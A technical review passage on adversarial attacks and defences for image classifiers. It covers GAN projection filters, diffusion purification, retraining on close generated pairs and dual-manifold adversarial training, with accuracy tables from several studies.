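| Single-step attack (FGSM), 0.05 | 1% | 82% |
| Single-step attack, 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| Single-step attack, 0.2 | 0% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 77% |
| Carlini-Wagner, number of changed values | 0% | 65% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 66% |

At 0.05, the attack lowers the filtered classifier's accuracy by only 2 points. The filter lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13 points, because the generator rebuilds some faces badly. If all mistakes matter equally, the filter helps overall only when more than about 14% of incoming images are attacked at 0.05.

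The group also tried the filter on ImageNet. They had no good generator for it, so they used a "deep image prior", an untrained convolutional network whose weights the filter adjusts to reproduce each image. This raised a ResNet-152's accuracy from 5% to 49% against the weakest attack and from 2% to 40% against one five times as large, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 71% to 52%. For the strongest attack, they had to stop the fitting after 100 steps because a longer run also reproduced the adversarial pattern, and stopping that early lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 35%. The network could eventually copy almost anything, so the protection came from stopping early rather than from a limit on the network's range.

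Defense-GAN's results on MNIST look even better. Under a single-step attack of size 0.3, its four test classifiers were 2% to 33% accurate without the filter and 96% to 99% accurate with it. These were white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the classifier and the defence. In black-box tests, the attacker can only submit images and see their labels, and so trains a substitute classifier to attack instead.

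For one of the classifiers, the filtered accuracy was higher in the white-box test than in the black-box tests. This should have raised doubts, because a white-box attacker has more information and should never be less successful. The accuracy was 98.8% in the white-box test and 93.1% or 91.4% in the black-box tests, depending on the substitute. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was 87.9% in the white-box test and 58.6% or 47.9% in the black-box tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this pattern among the signs that a defence is merely hiding useful gradients from the attack. In Defense-GAN, a gradient has to pass back through 200 steps of descent, which makes it nearly useless.

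### Why close pairs pass through the filter

An image that is already in the range is its own nearest image in the range. If $P$ stands for a perfect projection, then $P(G(z)) = G(z)$ for every latent code, and the filtered classifier gives the same output as the unfiltered one:

$$C(P(G(z))) = C(G(z))$$

Both images in a close pair therefore reach the classifier unchanged, which gives them the same conflicting labels as before. The rejection step doesn't help, because each image is at distance zero from the range.

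A perfect filter would even spread such errors, because it gives every image outside the generator's range the label the classifier assigns to the nearest image inside it. If the classifier mislabels $G(z')$, every input that projects onto $G(z')$ gets the same wrong label, including inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly without the filter.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, make a related objection to any filter that uses a separately trained generator. The generator and the classifier may rely on very different features, so the classifier can misclassify an image that the generator treats as ordinary. The paper instead builds the classifier itself from a generative model. This classifier chooses the class under which the image is most probable, and it can reject an image that is improbable even under that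 class. Such classifiers exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST and 90% at telling aeroplanes from frogs, but two of the fully generative versions stayed below 50% on the ten-class CIFAR-10 task.

### What the imperfect projection changed

Defense-GAN only approximates the projection, and this accidentally gave it some protection. Athalye and colleagues searched a generator's range for misclassified images close to MNIST test digits, and found one for every digit they attacked. On average, the changes were 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool the classifier without the filter. These images would have defeated a perfect projection, but Defense-GAN's gradient descent ended at other codes and moved the images away from the points where the classifier failed.

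They then designed an attack that accounted for the approximate projection. It reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, their best reported result against it. In 2019, Jalal and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 3%, or 5% with Defense-GAN's original settings. Almost all of the defense's apparent robustness was therefore due to the limits of the earlier attack.

The same imprecision helped the CelebA filter. The two faces in a close pair are usually no more than about 1.6 apart, so a reconstruction with a larger error can easily put both on the same side of the decision boundary. A better optimiser would reproduce the pair more accurately and remove the protection. The 2017 version already warned against relying on it for security.

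### Two conflicting figures for CelebA

The 2019 version seems to contradict itself about the filtered gender classifier. According to the text, none of the close pairs changed the output of the full system, including the filter, but the results table lists that system's accuracy under the pair search as 0%.

The statement in the text most naturally describes a transfer test. The experimenters find pairs that fool the classifier without the filter, then pass both images through the real filter, which starts from new random codes. This tests whether pairs found without accounting for the filter's imprecision still fool the classifier after filtering, but not whether a search that accounted for that imprecision would succeed.

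The table's 0% is harder to interpret, since accuracy requires a correct label and a generated pair has none. The score may come from counting a pair as an error whenever the classifier gives its images different labels. It may also depend on assuming a perfect projection, which would make the full system's output on the pair the same as the classifier's. But only about 53% of the searches in the 2017 experiment produced a valid pair with different labels, so a score of 0% would then require a stronger search or several attempts per case. If each attempt succeeded independently 53% of the time, all eight attempts would fail in only 0.2% of cases.

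The table may instead describe an attack on the filter as it actually runs, as the 3% for Defense-GAN does. The two statements could still both be true, because they would concern different images. The 0% is the safer figure for judging security under any of these readings, because an attacker can take the filter into account when searching for pairs, and the MNIST results show how quickly protection from an imprecise projection can disappear.

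### Generators that join separate classes

Projection can also fail because the generator's range has the wrong shape. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) considers data whose classes lie on manifolds separated by a gap. A generator that draws its codes from one normal distribution can't reproduce that gap. Its images change continuously with the code, so it also produces images that connect the classes.

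Their theorem compares the regions where the generator's probability density and the real data's exceed a threshold. If the latent distribution combines fewer normal distributions than the data has separate pieces, the generator's high-density region has a different number of pieces from the data's. The generator therefore produces some point where its own density is above the threshold but the real data's is below it. The filter can return such a point as the "nearest natural image".

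The theorem requires the gap between classes to be large compared with the noise in the data. That condition is more plausible for digits than for small pictures of men's and women's faces, where the classes may well overlap.

Jang and colleagues tested the consequences on points in a plane arranged as two crescents, three spirals or two circles. They moved each test point 0.2 from its curve, at a right angle, and measured how far the filter's output was from the point's original position. One generator used a separate normal distribution for each class, and the other used one fewer distribution than there were classes.

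| Data | Average error, one distribution too few | Average error, one per class |
|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

If these distances are on the same scale as the attack's 0.2, the poorly matched generator left the points three to eight times further from their original positions than the attack had. On the spirals, even the better generator left them further away than the attack had. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, which suggests that many points returned close to their original positions while others ended far away.

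Jang and colleagues saw searches fail in two ways. Some started on the wrong class's curve and got stuck there, and others ended on the bridge. The class-aware filter also started a search in each class, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of the better generator from that of better starting points. When they gave both filters the same number of starts in another test, the class-aware one still produced decision boundaries closer to those of an ideal projection.

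Removing the bridges would remove some of the ambiguous images that the pair search finds, but not close pairs inside one class's range, where the classifier makes a mistake. A filter with a separate range for each class also does part of the classification, because it chooses which class's range is nearest to the input.

### Diffusion purification in recent evaluations

Many newer filters use diffusion models. DiffPure, the usual reference method, doesn't search for the nearest image in a range. It adds random noise to the input and then runs the diffusion model's denoising process:

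$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial pattern while leaving the main content of the picture intact.

Computing an exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations approximated it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed full gradients instead and got much lower accuracies. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports further results from other groups. The figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under the usual attack, which changes pixel values by up to 8 grey levels.

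| Gradient available to the attack | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated, in the original DiffPure paper | 70.64% | reported by Liu and Wei |
| Approximate | 81.45% | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* |
| Full | 46.84% | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* |
| Exact, averaged over the noise | 55.96% | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* |
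| From a later re-evaluation | 45.83% | reported by Liu and Wei |
| Exact, with the noise fixed and known | 16.8% | reported by Liu and Wei |

The tests differ in detail, so small differences between rows mean little. An accuracy of about 46% is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network without a filter. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* re-evaluated GDMP, another diffusion purifier, its accuracy fell even further, from 90.10% to 40.97%.

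The 16.8% estimates how much protection remains once randomness no longer hinders the attack. It doesn't predict a deployed filter's accuracy, because an attacker would not normally know the filter's random noise in advance. Researchers still disagree about which setting is the fairer test.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images farther from the originals, contrary to what the projection argument predicts. Their attack moved CIFAR-10 images an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased that distance to 3.64. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no random noise, the distance was still 2.81. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely restore the original and mostly smooth the perturbation or redirect it.

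The genuine part of the protection comes from compression. When Liu and Wei used the same random noise for many slightly different versions of one image, the purified versions formed a cluster with a radius of 0.24, down from 1.00 before purification. An attacker's change to the input therefore shrinks during purification. When the noise varied, the radius grew to 3.28, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a direction that works every time.

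More recent papers take these problems into account, but not always fully. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that PGD averaged over the noise is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that testing a defence without attacks tailored to it often overstates its robustness, and names the amount of computation diffusion purifiers need as a major drawback.

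*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on pictures of web-shop pages instead of small photographs. Its DC-4 purifier was 90% accurate on 200 unaltered pages and 87.5% accurate on 60 attacked ones, but the attacker didn't know about the defence. An attack adapted to the defence being used reduced the accuracy of two simpler filters, JPEG compression and added noise, from about 40% to 8% and 12% respectively. The 87.5% therefore doesn't measure how well DC-4 would work against an attacker who knew about it.

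Liu and Wei found that the compression acts mainly on changes that leave the manifold, while changes along it largely survive. If one face in a close pair has a slightly heavier beard than the other, a purifier with fixed noise would probably preserve that difference, and the classifier could still give the faces different labels.

Averaging the classifier's output over many random purifications would soften the jump, but noise alone guarantees very little. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image, $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, and let $d$ be the distance between the two images. The purifier receives only the noisy versions, whose distributions overlap, so the average probability of a class can differ between the images by at most

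$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

with $\Phi$ defined as before. At the nominal CelebA limit of $d = 1.57$, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a face about as far as the distance between two unrelated faces. The bound still permits a jump of 88 percentage points. Lowering it to 20 points takes a $\sigma$ of 3.1, more than the whole range from black to white. This is a worst case, and a real classifier would probably change less, but any further smoothing has to come from the denoiser or the classifier itself.

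## Retraining the classifier on close pairs

A projection filter passes both images of a close pair to the classifier unchanged, so removing the jump in confidence requires changing the classifier. Jalal and colleagues do this with the Robust Manifold Defense, which is adversarial training that uses the pair search instead of the usual attack on real images.

### The training objective

The method looks for classifier parameters $\theta$ that solve a min-max problem with two terms:

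$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le \tau} D\big(C_\theta(G(z)),\, C_\theta(G(z'))\big) \;+\; (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the largest difference $D$ between the classifier's outputs on any pair within the distance limit $\tau$, here $2\eta + 2\varepsilon$. The second is the ordinary classification loss on $N$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The weight $\mu$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

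Retraining alternates between searching for close pairs and adjusting the classifier, as in ordinary adversarial training. Each adjustment can leave steep jumps elsewhere, so the next adjustment needs a new search.

The pair term uses no labels and is low whenever nearly identical images get nearly identical outputs, whatever those outputs are. This suits ambiguous faces, because nobody has to decide whether a generated face is a man's before training on it. But the term can't correct a mistake that the classifier makes on both images. If an obviously male face gets 99% "female" in both versions, the pair term is zero, and only the labelled photographs can correct the mistake.

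A useless classifier can also make the pair term zero by giving every image a 50% probability of "male", since its outputs for the two images in each pair are then identical. The invented figures below compare this classifier with two that recognise faces. $D$ is the squared distance between the outputs, and the two classes are equally common. The last three columns give the whole objective, where lower is better.

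| Classifier | Largest jump on a close pair | Pair term | Classification loss | μ = 0.005 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 99% to 1% | 1.92 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1.83 |
| Gradual | 60% to 40% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Constant | none | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

When $\mu$ is very small, the steep classifier has the lowest total, so retraining would change little. The gradual classifier has the lowest total over a wide middle range. Above a $\mu$ of about 0.88, the constant classifier has the lowest total, and retraining would make the classifier unable to tell faces apart.

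Retraining can spread the change in a classifier's output over many close pairs, but it can't bring the pair term to zero if the classifier still distinguishes the two classes. Suppose a path of generated images, 16 units long, leads from a man's face to a woman's. Eleven equal steps cover it, each shorter than 1.57, the nominal limit in the CelebA experiment. If the probability of "male" falls from 99% to 1% along the path, at least one of those steps lowers it by about 9 points or more.

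The choice of $D$ affects what the classifier learns. For faces, Jalal and colleagues used the squared distance between the two outputs, which is zero whenever they agree. For digits they used the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. This equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first output, so it also penalises uncertainty that the two images share. With two classes, the cross-entropy is 0.69 if both outputs are 50/50 and 0.06 if both are 99/1. Cross-entropy therefore favours confident agreement, which is the wrong incentive for an ambiguous image.

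Jalal and colleagues expected the method to have two advantages over training with PGD. The search adjusts far fewer numbers (256 for two face codes, against 12,288 colour values), which should make the inner maximisation easier. It can also find weaknesses far from any training photograph. The main disadvantage is that a poor generator requires a loose distance limit, which allows pairs with real differences. For example, training the classifier to give a bearded face and a clean-shaven one the same output would teach it to ignore beards. Jalal and colleagues warn that such a classifier may become "overly defensive" and less robust on real images.

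### Retraining the face classifier

For CelebA, Jalal and colleagues ran 500 steps of pair search in every training step. They added the distance between the classifier's outputs on the resulting pairs to the cross-entropy loss on ordinary photographs. The search took more than twelve times as many steps as the 40-step PGD attack in their digit experiment, and each step ran the generator as well as the classifier.

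They then ran a new 10,000-step search against the retrained classifier. Every pair it returned was valid. The flip rate was 22%, down from 57% before retraining, and the mean KL divergence was 0.08, down from 2.47. A divergence of 0.08 corresponds, for example, to a "male" probability of about 60% on one image and 40% on the other.

With a mean this low, at most 1.8% of the pairs can have jumped from 99% to 1%, because such a jump has a divergence of 4.50 and no pair can have a negative divergence. If the flipped pairs accounted for all of the divergence, they would have averaged 0.36, equivalent to a change from about 71% to 29%. The remaining label changes are therefore mostly mild. A flip rate of zero isn't a sensible target, since any classifier that uses both labels must change its answer somewhere in the range.

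The test search was also 20 times as long as the searches used in training, so the retrained classifier can withstand more than a short search. But the share of valid pairs may have risen partly because the distance penalty dominates when the outputs can barely move apart, which draws the images closer together. Some of the fall in divergence could then come from closer pairs.

Jalal and colleagues also tested the retrained classifier on the pairs that the search had found against the original classifier. The mean divergence on these was only 0.007, equivalent to about 53% against 47%, and the flip rate was 18%. The new search produced a divergence 11 times as large because it could adapt to the retrained classifier, so testing only on the old pairs would have exaggerated the improvement.

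For the flipped pairs, a low divergence shows that the classifier became less certain, because their outputs can be similar only if both are near 50%. It doesn't show this in general, because two outputs of 99% "male" also have a divergence of zero. Jalal and colleagues plot both classifiers' outputs for a random selection of the old pairs, and the retrained classifier is less confident on these borderline faces.

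Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 97%. That is plausible if few photographs lie in the region where the retrained classifier became less certain. A probability can also move towards 50% without changing the label.

### The retrained classifier behind the filter

Jalal and colleagues tested the retrained classifier against other attacks only in combination with the projection filter. The table gives accuracy on CelebA. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the single-step attack in small steps. The number after each pixel attack's name is the size of the attack.

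| Input | Original classifier, no filter | Original classifier with filter | Retrained classifier with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Pair search | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Single-step attack, 0.05 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| Single-step attack, 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 77% |
| BIM, 0.05 | 0% | 71% | 85% |
| BIM, 0.1 | 0% | 63% | 76% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

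With the filter in place, retraining raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 84% to 90%, probably because the filter slightly changes each face and the retrained classifier reacts less to slight changes within the generator's range. Accuracy is still 7 points lower than with the retrained classifier alone.

Retraining helped most against the repeated attacks, with gains of 13 or 14 points, but accuracy against the single-step attack of size 0.1 fell from 80% to 77%. Across the three attacks at that size, the filtered system's accuracy ranged from 62% to 80% before retraining and from 75% to 77% afterwards, so retraining made the system much less sensitive to the type of attack.

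A generated pair has no correct label, so the 90% under the pair search is as hard to interpret as the 0% for the original system. Whatever the 90% means, the search still changes some labels, since the new pairs had a flip rate of 22% on the retrained classifier.

The table has no column for the retrained classifier without the filter. That classifier's results under PGD would show directly whether training on generated pairs protects real photographs.

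### Retraining a digit classifier

The MNIST recipe combines close pairs with PGD training on real digits. Jalal and colleagues began with a classifier that had gone through 200 epochs of PGD training, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The attacks stayed within an L2 distance of 1.5. The generator was the decoder of a VAE, trained only on MNIST's training images. They then repeated a short cycle:

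1. Run the pair search for 500 steps to find 50 close pairs.
2. Take one gradient step to lower the average cross-entropy between the two outputs of each pair, multiplied by 0.01.
3. Run PGD training for five more epochs.

After about ten cycles, they kept the version with the best accuracy under attack on 5,000 validation digits. This recipe alternates between the two terms instead of mixing them with a weight $\mu$ in each step, so the frequency of the pair steps sets the balance.

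The comparison includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss combines the ordinary classification loss with the difference between the classifier's outputs on a real image and on an attacked copy. The second part needs no label either, but the real image is always a training image, and the attack changes its pixels directly. The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST test digits.

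| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | PGD training and close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, distance 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| PGD, distance 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| PGD, distance 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| PGD, distance 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

At a distance of 1.5, the error rate under the 40-step attack fell from 10.1% to 3.7%. The results at 2.5 are more surprising, since none of the three classifiers was trained on attacks that large. From 1.5 to 2.5, the error rate rose by almost 14 points for the PGD-trained classifier and more than 22 for TRADES, but only about one for the classifier retrained on close pairs. Such a small increase is a reason to test that classifier with stronger attacks before treating its robustness as real.

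The paper's stated gains don't match its table. The text gives an improvement of 8% over the initial classifier, but the table shows 6.3 points at the training distance. A caption gives an improvement of at least 5% over the state of the art, but the table shows a lead of 4.4 points over TRADES at the same distance. The relative gains, 7.0% and 4.8%, don't match the stated figures either. The introduction gives a different comparison, 95% against 90.26% for TRADES. The retrained classifier did better in every comparison, but only the table reports the results in detail.

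The gain is oddly large given how little the pairs contribute to training. In each cycle, the classifier takes one step on 50 pairs, then trains on 275,000 attacked digits (five passes through 55,000). PGD training eventually reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training digits, but accuracy on attacked test digits levels off at about 90% after 10 to 20 epochs. Jalal and colleagues hypothesize that the pair step pushes the parameters away from this poor solution, and that further PGD training then reaches a better one.

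If that is right, the content of the pairs may matter less than the push they give the parameters. A control could replace each pair step with a random parameter change of the same size, followed by the same five epochs. Similar accuracy would mean that the close pairs themselves had added little. Another control could omit the push and only continue the PGD training, although the early levelling-off suggests that this would not help much.

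### What happens with too many pairs

Jalal and colleagues tried three, five and eight epochs of PGD training between pair steps, and five worked best on the validation digits. With too many generated pairs, the classifier's accuracy could fall to chance even on the training set. They attribute this to the classifier overfitting to the generator's artefacts. For example, VAE images tend to be smoother than real handwriting, and a classifier that adapts to such differences can get worse at classifying real digits.

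Another possible explanation is the objective. The pair step contains no classification loss, so its easiest solution is to give every image the same digit with high confidence. That classifier would be right about 10% of the time on MNIST's ten classes, the same as random guessing. Frequent pair steps would push the classifier towards this solution faster than PGD training could bring it back.

The outputs of a failed classifier would help to separate the two explanations. If it gave nearly the same probabilities for every real digit, the pair term would have made it constant. If its outputs were varied but wrong on real digits and sensible on generated ones, that would point to artefacts in the generated images. A better generator would fix only the problem with artefacts. Fixing a constant classifier would require fewer pair steps or some labelled images in each pair step.

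### From generated images to real photographs

Jalal and colleagues argue that if a classifier has no adversarial examples in the range of a good generator, it has none near real images either. They base this on the derivation of the distance limit. For any photograph $x$ near the range and its altered copy $x'$, the projections $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ fall within this limit, so training covers that pair too.

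That derivation concerns distances between images. The conclusion concerns the classifier's outputs, for which the triangle inequality gives

$$\|C(x)-C(x')\| \le \|C(x)-C(G(z))\| + \|C(G(z))-C(G(z'))\| + \|C(G(z'))-C(x')\|$$

Retraining on close pairs limits only the middle term. The first term is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the photograph and on its projection, and the last is the same difference for the altered copy. Either can be large even when an image is close to its projection, because a small change to an image can change the output a lot, as it does in an adversarial example.

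The argument works with a projection filter because the filtered system never classifies $x$ or $x'$ directly. It outputs $C(G(z))$ and $C(G(z'))$, so only the middle term matters. If no pair within the limit changes the probability of "male" by more than 20 points, an attack cannot change the label of any photograph whose projection gets more than 70% for one class.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst pair and the filter either finds the nearest image in the range or rejects inputs whose reconstruction is too far away. It also doesn't cover the pixel attacks in the CelebA table, which move a face much further than that experiment's distance limit. The retrained system lost 4 to 6 points of accuracy to those attacks at 0.05, and 13 to 15 points at 0.1.

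Without the filter, the argument fails even if the generator is perfect. Suppose each image has only two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is zero in every photograph and the generator produces exactly the images with $b = 0$. If the classifier's log-odds for "male" are $a + 1000b$, its output changes gradually with $a$ among generated images, so the pair search finds nothing wrong. But an attacker who changes $b$ by 0.01 can move the log-odds from 5 to −5, and the probability from 99.3% to 0.7%. The weight of 1,000 doesn't affect the output for any photograph or generated image, so neither term of the training objective would reduce it. A filter would undo the attack by setting $b$ back to zero.

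The same thing can happen with curved surfaces in many dimensions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020. If a smooth surface has fewer dimensions than the space around it, some functions equal zero on the surface but rise or fall steeply away from it. Their slopes perpendicular to the surface can be almost anything, as long as they are the slopes of some function. Adding such a function to a classifier's logits would leave its outputs on the surface unchanged but could make it extremely sensitive to movement off the surface.

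The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist. *How to track your tangent space* cautions that the network's capacity and the training process constrain these slopes in trained networks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the gap matters in practice.

On CelebA, without any attack, the retrained classifier labelled 97% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 90% after projection. At least 7% of the photographs therefore got a different label when the filter replaced them with their projections. Poor reconstructions may justify some of these changes, but the classifier's output on a projection clearly doesn't determine its output on the photograph.

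### A test with images exactly in the range

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed the uncertainty about reconstruction errors by building a dataset of images that a generator can produce exactly. They trained a style-based GAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with the closest image they could find among the GAN's possible outputs. This gave 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images.

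ResNet-50 classifiers were trained against two kinds of attack. Pixel attacks changed each colour value by up to 4 grey levels and could create images that the generator can't produce. Latent attacks changed each number in the generator's style code by up to 0.02, so the generator could still produce the altered image. The table gives accuracy on the test images, with 50 steps for both attacks.

| Attacks used in training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
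|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel, 5 steps | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent, 1 step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent, 5 steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Pixel and latent, 5 steps each | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on latent attacks improved accuracy on unaltered images and gave some resistance to latent attacks, but almost none to pixel attacks. Results were similar on the original photographs, where the two classifiers trained only on latent attacks were 0.19% and 0.35% accurate under the pixel attack, compared with 37.32% after training only on pixel attacks.

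This isn't an exact test of the Robust Manifold Defense. Lin and colleagues attacked labelled images one at a time and trained with those labels, while the pair search chooses both images freely and needs no label. But they attribute the failure to training that never includes an attacked image outside the generator's range, and that reason applies to close pairs too. The labelled photographs in the Robust Manifold Defense may lie slightly outside the range, but nobody chose them to expose the classifier's weaknesses there.

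Other evidence suggests that robustness to latent attacks is largely separate from robustness to pixel attacks. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. Classifiers trained on more images made fewer ordinary errors and resisted latent attacks better, but without adversarial training, they were about as vulnerable to pixel attacks as those trained on fewer. Training on latent attacks improved accuracy more when the researchers knew the true manifold than when they approximated it with a generator.

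When both attacks matter, Lin and colleagues got better results by training a classifier on both than on either alone. This classifier was nearly as accurate under the pixel attack as one trained only on pixel attacks, and almost three times as accurate under the latent attack. It also did better against some changes it had not trained on, such as an attack that adds artificial fog, where its accuracy was 32%, compared with 20% after pixel training.

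They also added to TRADES a label-free latent term that penalises the difference between the classifier's outputs on an image and on a latent change of it. This is closer to the pair term, although one of the two images is still a training image. Accuracy rose from 8.92% to 26.82% under the latent attack and by 3.3 points without an attack, but fell from 46.06% to 42.57% under the pixel attack. A label-free comparison can add robustness within the range, but in this experiment it was no substitute for pixel training and slightly weakened its effect.

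The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) valued the dataset as a way to test defences based on a generator's range, but did not believe that the combined defence works. That doubt doesn't affect the finding that latent training fails under pixel attacks, because a stronger attack could only lower the 0.03% and 0.25% further.

Jalal and colleagues tested their digit classifier without a filter, and it resisted pixel attacks. But it had also gone through PGD training before and after every pair step, so this resistance doesn't show whether robustness spreads outwards from the generator's range.

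Generators can also support adversarial training without a search for close pairs. Researchers already use diffusion models to make extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model, which consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead uses generators to model natural variation in the data, so that a classifier can learn to handle changes that occur without an attacker.

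## Training on boundary images with hard or soft labels

The pair term makes a classifier's outputs agree but doesn't determine what they should be. An alternative is to give each generated image its own label and train on it as usual. A hard (one-hot) label suits an image that everyone reads the same way, but not a face that people disagree about. A soft label can express the uncertainty, but it requires a way to choose the probabilities.

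### Keeping the label of the original image

The simplest source of a hard label is the training image from which a search starts. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* uses it for on-manifold adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3} \; \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, C_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_i+\zeta))\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent code of training image $x_i$, and $\zeta$ is its shift, as in the latent search described earlier. The class-specific generators are meant to keep the label $y_i$ correct. Unaltered images make up the other half of the training data.

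Stutz and colleagues tested the method on FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA faces shrunk to 56 by 48 pixels. On FONTS and EMNIST, the success rate of latent attacks closely followed test error as it fell across classifiers trained on different numbers of images. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less similar to the classifiers' real errors.

Training on the attacked images lowered test error most on FONTS, especially with few training images. Error still fell when a learned generator replaced the true manifold. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and it faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose images are harder to generate. Random latent shifts didn't help, so the gain came from searching for the worst shift, not just from having more images.

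### Why robustness on the manifold tracks test error

Stutz and colleagues claim that robustness on the manifold "is essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so a classifier that mislabels it has made an ordinary test error, though one found by deliberate search. A pixel attack on an EMNIST digit usually changes background pixels that are always black in real data. That image would never appear in the test set, so test error doesn't measure how the classifier performs on it.

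This account fits the earlier finding that more training images barely changed a classifier's resistance to pixel attacks. Against simple fully connected networks, the attacks' success rate stayed near 100% however many training images were used. Stutz and colleagues conclude that better generalisation doesn't make a given network less robust to pixel attacks. Adversarial training on pixel attacks does make the task harder, and it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images as normal training to reach the same test accuracy.

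The word "essentially" matters because test error is an average, while an attack looks for the worst image nearby. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that with a 1% error rate, at least 9% of latent codes lie within one unit of an error. The two percentages fall together, but many ordinary images can still be close to an error when a classifier makes very few test errors.

Keeping the original label is also safe only if the generator can't produce images of another class. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, some shifted digits turned into other digits, even though they had cut the limit on the shift from 0.3 to 0.1. Test error was slightly higher than with normal training. The face generator in the CelebA pair search also produces both classes, so it isn't safe to keep the original label for its images.

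### Attacking pixels and latent codes together

Latent attacks with hard labels leave a classifier open to pixel attacks, and the reverse is also true. Lin and colleagues therefore add the two losses in dual manifold adversarial training. For a training image $G(w_i)$ that a style-based GAN makes from the style code $w_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, C_\theta(G(w_i)+\delta)\big) \;+\; \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty<\eta} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, C_\theta(G(w_i+\zeta))\big) \Big\}$$

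A single generator makes all ten classes, so the label is safe only because the latent limit, $\eta = 0.02$, is small.

The most useful results are for attacks that none of the classifiers were trained on. The table gives accuracy on images the generator can produce. The elastic attack warps the image, the Gabor attack adds striped noise, and the JPEG attack exploits image compression.

| Unseen attack | Trained on pixel attacks | Trained on latent attacks | Trained on both |
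|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 28.4% | 51.2% |
| Elastic | 50.3% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Gabor | 50.4% | 5.2% | 51.6% |
| JPEG | 10.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| L2 | 42.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% |

Training on both pixel and latent attacks did best in every row. The gain over pixel training was about 12 points for fog, which changes the whole picture smoothly, but only 1 point for Gabor noise. Adding latent attacks probably helps most with changes that resemble natural variation, although the 9-point gain against L2 attacks doesn't fit that pattern.

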